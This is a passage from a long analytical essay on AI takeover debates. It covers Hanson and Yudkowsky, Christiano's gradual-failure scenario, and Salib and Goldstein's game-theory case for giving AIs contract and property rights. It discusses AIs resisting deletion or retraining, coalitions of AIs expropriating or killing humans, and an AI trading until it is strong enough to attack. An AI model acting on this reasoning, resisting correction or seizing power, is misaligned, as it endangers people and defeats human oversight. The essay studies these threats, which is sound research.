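| 4 | 2.25 | 33.75 | 16 times |
| 10 | 0.035 (about a day) | 35.96 | 1,024 times |

The total never exceeds 36 months, however many doublings there are. If speed rises smoothly instead of jumping at the end of each step, the limit is about 26 months.

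Nobody can do infinite computation in finite time, and Yudkowsky expected physical limits to end the process. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and used it only to illustrate how strongly progress can speed up further progress. The scenario also involves only faster minds, and he thought better-designed minds were more important.

Hanson objected that the model left out factors that even the simplest growth models include. He added in a later post that many things in an economy speed each other up, but growth is usually steady and exponential because other things slow it down. One such factor is enough to keep the model from reaching infinity. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, the engineers need 18, 36 and 72 months of their own time, but they work one, two and four times as fast. Every doubling then takes 18 calendar months, so the growth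 rate stays constant. Yudkowsky accepted that progress could stall in this kind of loop if the returns to research were poor.

The model also gives no reason to think that one project would win, since everyone in it uses the same chips. But it can show why a lead matters more when growth is accelerating. Suppose two groups follow the same path a month apart and share nothing. If computer speed doubles every 18 calendar months, the leader's computers are always about 4 percent faster. On Yudkowsky's curve, the leader is twice as fast when it is a month from its limit and 31 times as fast when it is a day away. The slower group can still help to punish a thief when it is 4 percent behind, but probably not when it is 31 times slower.

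### Total war, singletons and shares in rivals

Hanson worried that talk of a decisive lead could itself cause a war. In *Total Tech Wars*, he argued that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. A group that expects its rivals to crush it will share nothing and put everything into winning, which gives the rivals reason to do the same. He noted that most conflicts in our society happen within "systems of peace and property", where the winners rarely use their gains to hurt the losers. He wanted new AI firms to seek profits and come to depend on one another, as other firms do.

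Yudkowsky replied that sharing discoveries could work only under certain conditions. If progress is smooth enough, nobody gets far ahead even without sharing. If it is steeper, a leader who shares stays close to the others and a leader who hoards can win, so what people expect of each other matters a great deal. But there may also be cliffs, where one more discovery lets a project take over even if everyone has shared everything until then. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and AI had cliffs.

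If AI does have cliffs, Hanson's advice to share isn't enough. But acting on a false belief in cliffs would be dangerous. Hanson gave the example of a person who reveals that he intends to squash an ant and badly underestimates how it can retaliate. An AI project that announced a plan to take over the world, even with kind intentions, might likewise provoke a war it couldn't win.

Yudkowsky feared a world without a singleton more than a world with one. In *Singletons Rule OK*, he predicted that agents able to attack one another would waste vast resources on defense and race to seize whatever remained in space, and that nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captive minds on his own computers. Hanson agreed that a singleton might be desirable if we could choose the kind, but feared the war that might be needed to create one.

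In another post from December 2008, Hanson divided the problem of AI safety into two questions. The first, project friendliness, is how the winners of a race to build AIs treat the losers. The second, product friendliness, is whether the AIs cooperate with their makers or rebel.

He proposed that rival groups in the race buy shares in each other. He had in mind the board game *Imperial*, whose players are bankers profiting from the First World War. A player who controls a threatened nation can fight or buy control of the nation that threatens it. Similarly, if two AI companies each owned 40 percent of the other, the loser of the race would still receive 40 percent of the winner's profits, so it would have less reason to cut corners on safety or to attack the winner.

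Yudkowsky said he worried mainly about the AIs themselves, and cross-ownership does little to protect people from them. A share in an AI company pays nothing if the AI keeps the money and nobody can force it to hand the money over. Hanson expected developers to be careful because they would suffer from an AI rebellion too. He also compared AIs to pit bulls, whose owners should have to show that they could pay for any harm to the neighbors, perhaps through insurance. Insurers would then demand tests and slow development where necessary. This seems a sensible way to handle ordinary accidents, but an insurer can't pay for a takeover that destroys the insurer and the courts. Hanson conceded that if an AI could be extremely destructive, the project building it might receive a larger share of the gains than of the losses, which could justify wider regulation.

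### Would many AIs keep humans inside the law?

Toward the end of the debate, Yudkowsky objected that even if no AI gets far ahead of the others, AIs as a group may get far ahead of humans. He wrote that the AIs would then find it easy and profitable to agree to exclude humans from the legal system, since humans would be slow and defenseless and would contribute nothing.

Hanson answered that AIs would need their institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that it would be "far from easy" to exterminate humans without damaging those institutions. He also questioned why AIs should be completely selfish unless someone had specially designed them to be friendly.

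Part of the disagreement was about why humans obey the law. Yudkowsky thought they do so largely because of an inherited sense of honor. In failed states, he said, police stop buses to collect bribes, but truly selfish police would shoot the passengers and rob the bodies unless they hoped to collect again. Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that economists understand quite well how selfish agents can cooperate. Such agents would have to spend somewhat more on policing, he argued, but a global economy could survive.

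Yudkowsky then explained that his point about selfishness concerned humans, who can't watch everyone who might cheat them. An AI could monitor all its investments at once and read the source code of its advisers. He feared a world of many AIs because they would be so good at cooperating that they could easily leave humans out.

Hanson himself suggested that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to prove that they were honest or would keep a promise. AIs that could do this might trust each other without relying on a general habit of respecting property. They could rob humans and then prove to one another that they would stop there. This objection is harder for Hanson than the one about selfishness. But an AI would also have to know that the promise bound future versions of its partners, and that nobody had hidden part of a mind from inspection. If AIs can't get this assurance, they still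 have reason to fear the precedent that robbing humans would set.

Hanson weakened his position somewhat in *Two Visions of Heritage*. He expected future societies to enforce limited property rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace. These would give unproductive "ancients" a tiny fraction of all income, which would still be plenty to live on. But he thought nobody would enforce a system that gave most income to a few ancients. Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would come to reject such a system, and what exactly would go through their minds. Hanson said he would consider writing another post about it.

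Yudkowsky had found a real difficulty in Hanson's argument. If AIs can cancel large human claims while keeping their own contracts intact, expropriating humans doesn't always threaten the whole legal order. Hanson needs a reason why AIs wouldn't go on to cancel small claims too. His best reason is that AIs would gain little by taking a small share, so even a small risk would deter them. On this account, humans would be safest after their share of the economy had already become small.

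### What each man conceded

Hanson agreed that if one AI could suddenly take over the world, and nobody could prevent all other attempts to build such an AI, the only reasonable strategy was to try to build a friendly one first. He told Yudkowsky that on those assumptions he might well join his coalition. He wrote that Yudkowsky should go ahead if he were sure, although most people who thought the plan could succeed would see it as an act of war. Hanson found the speed of such a takeover the hardest assumption to believe.

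Yudkowsky said that if AIs couldn't improve themselves fast enough to take over, he would work on cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them), on improving human intelligence, and on brain emulation. He would try to have emulations set up a shared "Constitutional operating system", perhaps controlled by majority vote, to prevent the worst abuses. This resembles a common legal order, though he relied more on central control of computers than on property and trade.

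Hanson more or less accepted that his legal protections would fail if takeoff was as fast as Yudkowsky predicted, but Yudkowsky still expected a population of AIs to exclude humans even if takeoff was slow. A slow takeoff is therefore necessary for Hanson's case but not sufficient.

### The live debate of 2011 and deep learning

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Over the course of the debate, the number of audience members supporting the motion fell from 45 to 32, while the number opposing it fell from 40 to 33. The shift favored Hanson, but he remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

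Yudkowsky said he pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", and guessed that researchers needed about ten more large insights to build it. Hanson compared a mind to New York City. He said the city is good because of thousands of small things, and that a better-planned city in the desert would attract few people. He agreed that somebody should work on Yudkowsky's scenario, but thought it had only a small chance of happening. In a summary a few days later, he wrote that AI's recent successes came mostly from cheaper hardware and combining many small contributions, and owed little to new architecture.

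According to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go. The program used deep learning, in which many-layered networks learn from examples or practice, and it surpassed earlier programs without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because the program had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that computer scientists had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, and that one more did not show that a simple system could do everything people do. Two years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still thought it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better in the future.

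Go was a favorable case for Yudkowsky because a program can generate all the practice games it needs from the rules. Later language models fit neither man's view very well. In 2008 Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, yet these models learn much of what they know from raw text, using a fairly simple general design. But the text is an enormous stock of human content, in line with Hanson's view, and the leading models have come from several large companies in close competition rather than from a team in a basement.

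## Hanson's case for shared law over shared values

In October 2009, ten months after the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want. Most wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. When he asked how they would treat him if he became a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges. At a workshop shortly before, he had met about two dozen experts who were willing to accept very powerful robots but mostly agreed that it was very important to give them the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point, and explained why in a blog post, "Prefer Law to Values".

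### Choosing a country, choosing robots

Hanson begins with a person who has to leave her country and pick another. She would want friends nearby, demand for her skills, cheap goods and little risk of robbery or murder. She wouldn't look for a place full of stupid, sickly people so that she could feel superior, or choose a country by how its people answered the World Values Survey, a worldwide poll of people's beliefs.

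He then argues that she should use similar standards to decide whom to let into her own country. Capable immigrants who obey the law are good for her, and their values matter in only a few ways. They might vote to overturn the laws she depends on, or be unhappy enough to revolt. If they share her tastes, her favorite hiking trails will get crowded, but shops will stock more of the food she likes. Hanson thinks such effects usually matter much less than peace and productive work.

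People should likewise want robots to be as capable and law-abiding as possible while robots are not vastly more capable than humans, since the two will be trading partners. People needn't care much what robots want if robots get it mainly through trade. Once robots far surpass humans, humans will have few skills to sell. They will be like someone choosing a country to retire to, and will mainly need the robots to respect their property. Hanson expects the robot economy to be so rich that human savings would buy a comfortable life, though not a central role.

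People can ignore values when they choose a country partly because human values don't vary much, which weakens Hanson's starting point. People in every country need an atmosphere, for example, but AIs might be just as happy without one. The example of the hiking trails also becomes more serious when the newcomers want land, energy and sunlight on an enormous scale. If a retiree's savings grow tenfold while the price of the land and energy she needs grows twentyfold, she can afford half as much of them as before, even if everyone obeys the law.

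### What if AIs have their own law?

Hanson promised a prosperous retirement only if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans. A robot that ignored a human's title to a house would then weaken the titles that robots rely on.

He didn't say in 2009 what would happen otherwise, but we can work it out. Suppose AIs take their disputes to their own arbitrators, which decide in milliseconds, while humans keep using the county court. The AIs could ignore the court, or close it, without making contracts between AIs less secure. Human property would then depend on the AIs' goodwill or on whatever force humans still had. This separation could happen without hostility, simply because waiting months for a judge would be impractical for machines that trade thousands of times faster than people.

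In *The Rights Monster*, Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre (2026) argue that granting legal personhood to advanced AIs would be disastrous. To keep humans safe, they want natural persons to stay in control. Humans would need the protection Hanson expects from shared law only if that control failed, and the AIs that escaped it would then have little stake in a law that never recognized them.

A shared law could also ruin humans through rules that apply to everyone. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidize oxygen for everyone alive who needs it, but anyone born later would have to pay the market price. The AIs would outvote ten billion humans ten thousand to one. In *Roko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2020, J Bostock suggested that AIs might vote for taxes on land and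 matter so high that humans died out. AIs have no reason to fear a precedent that harms only creatures that breathe, or only owners who earn nothing. Hanson's condition therefore must cover who makes the law as well as who obeys it.

### Is a human among AIs like a retiree abroad?

If Portugal robbed an American who had retired there on a pension of $30,000 a year, her own government could protest or retaliate. Treaties also commit the two countries to treat each other's citizens decently, and Portugal wants tourists, investors and other retirees to keep coming. The retiree may have Portuguese grandchildren, and she can fly home if things go badly.

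Humans would have few of these protections in a world that AIs dominate. No home state could punish the AIs, so nobody could enforce a treaty with them. Humans would have nowhere else to go, and the AIs would have no later wave of human retirees to attract. Kinship might help a little, but nobody knows how much. Emulations would remember human families, and AIs trained on human writing might feel some attachment to humans.

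The American's pension also comes from the United States, so a host government that seized her house would gain the house but lose $30,000 a year in foreign spending. A human who owned shares in AI companies would live on what the AIs produced, so the AIs could keep the dividends by canceling the shares. That shareholder is more like someone who retires at home, where younger workers produce everything she consumes.

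Bostock gives three reasons why the young don't kill the old and divide their wealth. They want to retire someday, they care about their parents, and they would find it hard to coordinate against people who still have power. He thinks only the third reason might also protect humans from AIs, and he doubts it would hold back AIs much smarter than us for long. Hanson's book argued that the first reason applies to emulations because they grow old too, but other AIs may not. The retirement analogy shows how humans could live well without working, but it therefore gives little additional reason to expect them to be safe, and their safety still depends on the shared law.

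### Two objections from Hanson's readers

One reader of the 2009 post pointed out that if engineers can build robots that value obedience to the law, they can also give them other values, such as nonviolence, so there would be no need to choose. This is presumably right if "law-abiding" means a trait that engineers can reliably install. Hanson's position is more distinctive if the AIs obey because they would lose too much by breaking the law. Law would then work even when engineers had failed to give an AI the values they wanted. Shared law also requires less agreement among humans than shared values do. A church, a government and a software company would choose very different values for an AI, but all three could accept a rule against theft.

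Another reader wrote that people really fear a singleton that oppresses everyone else, as rulers with swords did for thousands of years. In his view, fair markets appeared only when societies stopped elites from cheating, and they might survive among AIs if the AIs are numerous and compete. He concludes that a good law must include ways to prevent centralized power. The economist Roger Myerson (2026) similarly warns in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions, and he wants societies to strengthen the local foundations of those institutions. "Prefer Law to Values" contains no plan for keeping power divided.

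### Paying successors to stay loyal

David Chalmers wrote a paper about what might happen after machines surpass human intelligence. His ideal was an AI that we could prove would always have certain benign values and would build only AIs that shared them. Hanson first commented on the paper in April 2010. In a later journal comment, summarized in *Chalmers Reply #2*, he proposed that societies instead strictly enforce contracts for retirement and inheritance. Older generations could save for their later years and pay younger generations to keep particular loyalties.

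Suppose a woman leaves a fund that pays AI caretakers $10,000 a year to keep a park open to humans. When newer AIs replace the caretakers, they get the money only if they keep the park open too. Nobody has to prove what the AIs value, now or in a thousand years. Hanson argued that Chalmers's ideal would require very strict controls over every later generation, while people have long experience with contracts like this one. If courts enforced such contracts simply and consistently, later generations would be reluctant to break them, for fear that other contracts would start to fail too. He admitted that this wouldn't work in every future.

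Such a contract does seem easier to write than a proof about the values of every future AI. But somebody still has to check that the park is open, and a loyalty such as "care about humans" is much harder to check. The same reader who imagined the end of oxygen said hyperinflation could wipe out old wealth. That would hurt people who held cash or bonds much more than people who held land or shares. The history of inheritance is also less reassuring than Hanson suggests. English and American courts long refused to let the dead control property indefinitely, and the rest of property law survived. AIs might conclude that they could also cancel very old human claims without endangering other property rights.

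### Would smarter agents cheat us more?

By 2019 many people who worried about AI had moved away from Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden takeover. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual failure in which AIs get very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. For example, AIs that run the police might reduce complaints by giving people a false sense of security. Companies would report high profits while manipulating their customers, and people would slowly lose control.

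Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that economists have studied this kind of problem for decades. In economics, an agent is anyone you pay to act for you. Agents can earn extra income, called agency rents, when you can't see everything they know and do. Hanson thought it plausible that what you lose this way grows roughly in proportion to the activity. For example, if a firm makes $100 and its manager diverts $10, the owner gets $90. If a better manager makes $200 and diverts $20, the owner gets $180. The better manager would have to divert more than $110 to leave the owner worse off than before.

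Hanson wrote that research on agents does not show that smarter agents are more of a problem, other things being equal. Its models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and still predict modest losses. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage a kingdom, and doubted that the child would be worse off with more capable helpers.

Edward V of England is an awkward case for Hanson. He was twelve in 1483 when his uncle Richard, whose job was to protect him, took his crown. Richard's intelligence mattered less than the fact that nobody could make him keep to the terms of his office. Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) made this objection to Hanson in general terms. The economic models assume that institutions can detect and punish abuses, and Armstrong argued that we can't count on this with powerful AIs.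 In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that economists had studied situations very different from the ones that worry people about AI, so their findings don't transfer easily.

Hanson's list of things that make agents harder to manage partly supports his critics. It includes actions that the employer and rival agents can't see, and agents who can easily coordinate with each other. Both problems seem likely to get worse when humans employ many copies of an AI to do work that humans can't follow. Hanson also conceded that AIs might save their income and eventually control most capital. He regarded this as a familiar concern, separate from Christiano's, but it could leave humans just as powerless.

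### Lawful capitalism

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, thousands of people signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI research. Hanson opposed it. In *AI risk, again* (2023), he argued that the next great economic transition would last roughly a decade if it followed earlier trends, giving companies plenty of time to find problems by testing. A LessWrong reader objected that he was extrapolating from only three earlier transitions.

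Hanson gave a fuller account in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette. He thought the most likely future was "lawful capitalism", in which many organizations supply many AIs, and law and competition push those organizations to make their AIs behave. He gave values a larger role than he had in 2009, writing that companies and customers roughly choose an AI's values, see them in its everyday behavior, and test them in unusual situations. They have good reason to do so because they bear most of the losses from failures. Where outsiders might be hurt more, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

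Hanson still expected AI wages to fall to about the cost of running an AI, so he argued that humans could afford to free AIs. If an AI earned $10 an hour and cost $9.90 to run, its owner would give up only ten cents an hour by freeing it, while keeping it as a slave might provoke a revolt. He advised people to own other things instead, such as land, patents and hardware.

Most people own very little of these. He recommended insurance for them that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets if AI suddenly took most jobs. He preferred this to a basic income paid out of local taxes because the AI industry might be concentrated in a few places. But a reader of his blog asked why anyone should expect insurers to honor these contracts if the owners of the machines had taken over the government. The insurance would protect people only while a legal system enforced the contracts.

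Hanson considered what he calls a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies takes everything. He granted that such revolutions have happened and could happen again, and that most humans might die in one. Any coalition might attempt one if it thought it had a temporary majority of force. He compared this to working adults today, who could kill all the retirees. Some people think compassion and morality prevent this, and they expect AIs to lack both. Hanson answered that, according to economists, people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval. He added that members of a successful coalition should also fear becoming the victims of a second revolution.

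Fear of punishment explains why an individual doesn't rob his neighbor, but it would do much less to restrain a coalition that held most of the world's force, because nobody would be left to punish it. Hanson's only argument against such a coalition is that its members would fear setting a precedent for a second revolution, an argument he had relied on since his 1994 essay about short and tall people.

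### The debate with Liron Shapira

In a 2024 interview, Hanson told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that people planning a trip check how often the locals break the law and whether a visitor could sue for damages, but don't poll the locals about their values. Shapira brought up his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson agreed that law can change suddenly. He said this matters less to a visitor, who might have been fine for a week even in 1935 Germany, than to someone retiring to a country, who has to judge how long its law will last.

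This concession is damaging because humans would live in an AI economy permanently. Shapira later added that he had meant Poland to stand for the whole world, with no other country to escape to. Crime statistics wouldn't help much either, because they record how people behave while the police are stronger than the criminals. Nobody has statistics for a society in which AIs are stronger than the police.

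Hanson repeated his advice against giving AIs separate legal, financial and political systems. He also put the chance that AI would destroy humanity below 1 percent. He thought this would require seven things, including a sudden jump in one AI's abilities, a failure to notice it, and a failure of all other AIs to oppose it. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the chance of all seven is about 0.8 percent. Shapira objected that they aren't independent, since an AI that suddenly became vastly smarter would also be better at hiding and at defeating its rivals. His objection seems correct, and a jump that large would defeat legal enforcement too.

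Hanson told Shapira that humans might still do some jobs better than AIs in 2100, and that he would start to worry if automation sped up sharply. Shapira thought it would be too late to act by then.

### AIs as descendants

Hanson increasingly treats fear of AI as fear of change in general. In a 2022 post quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he compared it to the fear of letting in too many foreigners, or of letting the young question too many traditions. In the Quillette essay, he accused people worried about AI of "othering" AIs, or treating them as a hostile group because they are different.

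In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) separates two beliefs that Hanson rejects. One is that AIs are more likely than future humans to commit murder, overthrow governments and violate property rights. The other is that AIs' values would lead to a nearly worthless future. Shared law addresses only the first concern. A perfectly law-abiding civilization could still fill the universe with things that no human would value, and Hanson needed a separate argument for why this shouldn't trouble us.

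In the more recent *AI is Acceleration*, apparently from February 2026, Hanson writes that throughout history descendants have become more capable than their living ancestors, changed their values against the ancestors' wishes, and won most conflicts with them. Ancestors have nevertheless made great sacrifices for their descendants. Hanson expects the same of AIs, which he regards as literally our descendants. He argues that preventing this would require powers over our descendants that no earlier generation has had. He still expects human wages to collapse and still recommends insurance.

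In 2009 Hanson promised humans a long and prosperous retirement if the law held. He hasn't withdrawn that, and AIs could win most conflicts through markets and votes while leaving human savings alone. But someone who expects the AIs to win has less reason to be confident that they will keep laws that suit humans. The comparison with children is also less comforting if change is as fast as Hanson expects. Parents usually die while their children's values are still fairly close to their own. In the Quillette essay, Hanson wrote that people now living might see changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. They would then have to rely on very distant descendants to respect their property.

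## Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AIs private-law rights

Hanson mostly relied on AIs to restrain one another. Salib and Goldstein, who drafted their article in 2024 and published it in the Virginia Law Review in 2026, ask what would restrain an AI if humanity were the only other party. They argue that trade would. An AI that can make contracts, own property and sue for harm can expect to gain from future trade with humans, so it has a reason not to attack them. This argument requires humans to have something to sell, but it doesn't require the AI to be kind or to face many rival AIs.

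### Why both sides would attack

The argument concerns moderately powerful AIs that can predict what others will do and plan around it, and whose goals differ at least partly from ours. "Moderately powerful" covers a wide range of AIs that might win or lose a fight with humans. Humans can simply switch off a weaker AI, while a strong enough one could defeat humanity at little risk to itself.

Under present law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to do so whenever a replacement would serve them better. For the AI, retraining is about as bad as deletion, because either way nothing is left to pursue its goal. If the AI resists, police, courts and perhaps soldiers will help the owner. Everyone shares the risk that the AI retaliates, though only the company benefits from the shutdown.

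A limited attack would make little sense for either side. An AI that killed one chief executive to avoid deletion would still face everybody else, and humans who only interrupted an AI would have to expect it to return better prepared. In the model, each side can therefore either launch an all-out attack or leave the other alone, though humans can attack simply by deleting a file.

The table gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

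| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and humans face the same choice. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their size.

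That order depends on several assumptions, such as that a surprise attack brings a large gain and that a side suffers less in a war if it was ready to fight. Salib and Goldstein admit that a different game might fit. If peace were worth 5,500 to each side, for example, neither would want to strike first, and the danger would come only from mistrust. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. Using the hardest case is a fair way to test a remedy, but they later use the same game to argue that granting rights adds little risk, and the choice favors their proposal in that argument.

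The model also treats all AIs as one player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic, because the first very capable AI might consist of millions of copies with identical goals. Such an AI is close to a singleton, the case where Hanson's argument fails. If trade could restrain it, the law-abiding AI economy view would be much stronger.

### Why a right not to be harmed is not enough

Salib and Goldstein conclude that AIs need rights before legal duties can work. The law could forbid AIs to attack and punish those that do, but an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose, so the threat of punishment would not deter it.

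Salib and Goldstein first consider rights like those that protect animals from cruelty. A company could not delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, but could still make it work all day without pay. With these rights, an AI in the model that obeys its exploiters gets 1,500 instead of 0, and the humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. Obeying beats the 1,000 the AI would get by fighting back, and exploiting the AI beats the 3,000 the humans would get by leaving it alone, so there is peace.

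In this peace, humans are safe only while they exploit the AIs. If humans became kinder and let the AIs pursue their own goals, the AIs could get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking, compared with 3,000 by holding back.

It is also fragile. Humans have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and they have to keep more than 3,000 or they would rather not exploit the AIs. So they need more than 4,000 to divide. When Salib and Goldstein lower the payoff for a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 3,999, no division meets both conditions.

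AIs would also have reason to doubt that the right would last, because every improvement in their treatment requires humans to give something up. The doubt grows if AIs are getting stronger, since humans might want to attack while they still can, and AIs that foresee this might attack first. Political scientists call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

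### What contracts change

A contract can leave both parties better off. Suppose a seller values her goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6. If he pays her 3, each ends up with 3. But whoever receives their side of the deal first does better by keeping both the goods and the money. Without a court to enforce the contract, both expect to be cheated, so they don't trade. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and courts solve it by penalizing cheating. In the model, a cheat gets 5 without a court but only 2 with one, so both parties prefer to keep their word and get 3.

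Humans and AIs can't prevent a war by signing a contract not to attack each other, since nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But they can make ordinary contracts. Humans might give an AI computing time for its own purposes in return for a vaccine design, and if the AI failed to deliver, the courts could still enforce the contract. The two sides can keep making such bargains, and each one gives both of them more to lose from a war.

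For contracts with an AI to work, the AI needs property rights so that it can keep what it earns. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of the merchants it arrested. Foreigners who had lent those merchants money couldn't get it back, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants at all. The AI also needs the protection of tort law, which lets people sue over injuries and damage. If anyone could smash an AI's computers without consequence, an offer of work would be closer to a threat. Corporations already have contract, property and tort rights, and their goals often conflict with those of their customers.

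In episode 44 of the AXRP podcast (2025), Filan asked Salib whether reputation could serve the same purpose without new rights. Most customers never sue an airline, but they can complain in public. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot. He said it works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and that large economies also need courts so that strangers can make commitments. He added that an AI's owner may now take anything the AI earns, and that a good reputation does not prevent this.

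### How much trade peace requires

The general condition comes from the theory of repeated games. Let *g* be what one side gains from each round of trade. Let *d*, the discount factor, be the value today of a gain of 1 in the next round. It is less than 1 if that side is impatient or thinks that trade might break down. Trading forever is then worth

*g* + *gd* + *gd*² + … = *g*/(1 − *d*)

Let *A* be what that side would gain on average by attacking now, allowing for the chance of defeat. Peace pays if

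*g*/(1 − *d*) > *A*

For example, if *g* is 1 and *d* is 0.95, trade is worth 20, so an AI that could gain 15 by attacking would rather trade. If human work loses half its value and *g* falls to 0.5, trade is worth only 10, and the same AI would rather attack, even though its goals and strength haven't changed.

A stronger AI can also gain more by attacking, even while trade is still worth 20. If victory is worth 30 and defeat nothing, an attack with an even chance of winning is worth 15. If the chance rises to 70 percent, an attack is worth 21, which is more than trade.

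In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side earns 3 per round of trade, and a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001, more than an attack is worth. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean that more rounds are needed. This is true only if the two sides are patient enough. With a discount factor of 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the discount factor has to exceed 0.9994.

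The longer a round lasts, the more patience this requires. If a round lasts a year, an AI would have to be almost indifferent between a reward now and the same reward years later. If it lasts a day, the AI could value rewards a year away about 20 percent less than rewards today. Salib and Goldstein say their numbers are only schematic, so this doesn't refute their argument. But their conclusion depends on how patient AIs will be, which nobody knows.

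The 1,667 rounds must also lie in the future. In the model, an attacker ends with 5,000 no matter how much it earned by trading beforehand. A real AI would presumably keep its savings and add whatever it seized, so past trade would give it little reason to hold back. If both sides know which round is last, neither has future trade to lose in that round, so both attack. Expecting this, they also attack in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result therefore requires trade without a fixed end. Salib told Filan that an end two million years away might not matter, but that a predictable end in the near future would probably cause a war now.

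In the model, traders grow richer without limit while the winner of a war gets a fixed prize. This is a more serious problem, because a victorious AI could invest what it took. Suppose the land and energy that humans use would be worth 2 per round to the AI, and trade with humans is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the AI would gain 40 from seizing those resources and lose 20 in trade. It should attack unless it would lose more than 20 on average in the war itself. In the long run, humans are safe only if their trade is worth more to the AI than the resources they use, or if war stays damaging enough to the AI. That requirement is much harder to meet than the condition in the article.

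### Trust, timing and evidence from human conflicts

Even if trade is worth more than attack, each side will attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein point out that their game has become a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. They argue that cooperation is the rational choice because its payoff is much higher.

Trade has to be worth more to an AI than Salib and Goldstein's threshold suggests. Suppose an AI thinks humans are equally likely to attack or to trade. If it attacks, it gets 1,000 when humans also attack and 5,000 when they trade, an average of 3,000. If it offers to trade, it gets nothing when humans attack, which is half the time. The trade must therefore be worth more than 6,000 to be the better bet, which takes 2,001 rounds instead of 1,667.

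Law could help by changing what each side expects. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant AIs rights before AIs become dangerous, as soon as the AIs can use them to their own benefit. Humans could get free work from AIs too weak to resist, so paying them anyway would be costly and would show that humans were sincere. Salib and Goldstein would wait until AIs can use the rights well because today's AIs sometimes make foolish bargains. Most American states let children cancel their contracts because children make foolish bargains too.

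Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies linking it with conflict. This is reasonable evidence that trade can reduce violence between groups of people, but none of these groups could replace another's workers by copying its own, as AIs might.

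### What if humans have nothing left to sell?

At first, humans could sell AIs computers, land and other resources. Once the AIs had bought what they wanted, humans would mainly have their labor to offer. Salib and Goldstein concede that if that labor were worthless to AIs, their scheme would fail, and AIs would again do best by seizing what humans had left.

Salib and Goldstein think human labor could keep its value for a long time, perhaps even after AIs do every job better, because of comparative advantage. The argument holds only if AIs are short of something that human workers don't use up, such as advanced computer chips, which people can live without. If AIs were short of energy, which humans also need, they might prefer to let humans starve.

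Filan also suggested that wages might fall below what a person needs to live, and that an AI might find it harder to explain a job to a human than to do it. Salib agreed that either could happen, and said his argument depends a great deal on it not being obvious that trade will run out. Filan asked whether people should then avoid looking into the question, or at least avoid telling the AIs what they found. Salib considered this but decided that it is probably better to know more, because people could then use law to steer toward futures in which trade lasts.

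His conclusion seems right, but it leaves humans in a weak position. AIs that understand economics better than we do would probably realize before we did that human labor was about to lose its value.

### When rights make AIs more dangerous

An AI that can earn money can also buy weapons, influence or research that makes it more capable. Salib and Goldstein describe how this could make their proposal backfire. In their scenario, humans give rights to a moderately powerful AI, which keeps the peace because it benefits from trade. It uses its earnings to grow until it can defeat humans with little loss to itself and no longer needs anything from them, and then it attacks. Humans might have won an earlier war and learned not to build such AIs, but they have no chance of winning this one.

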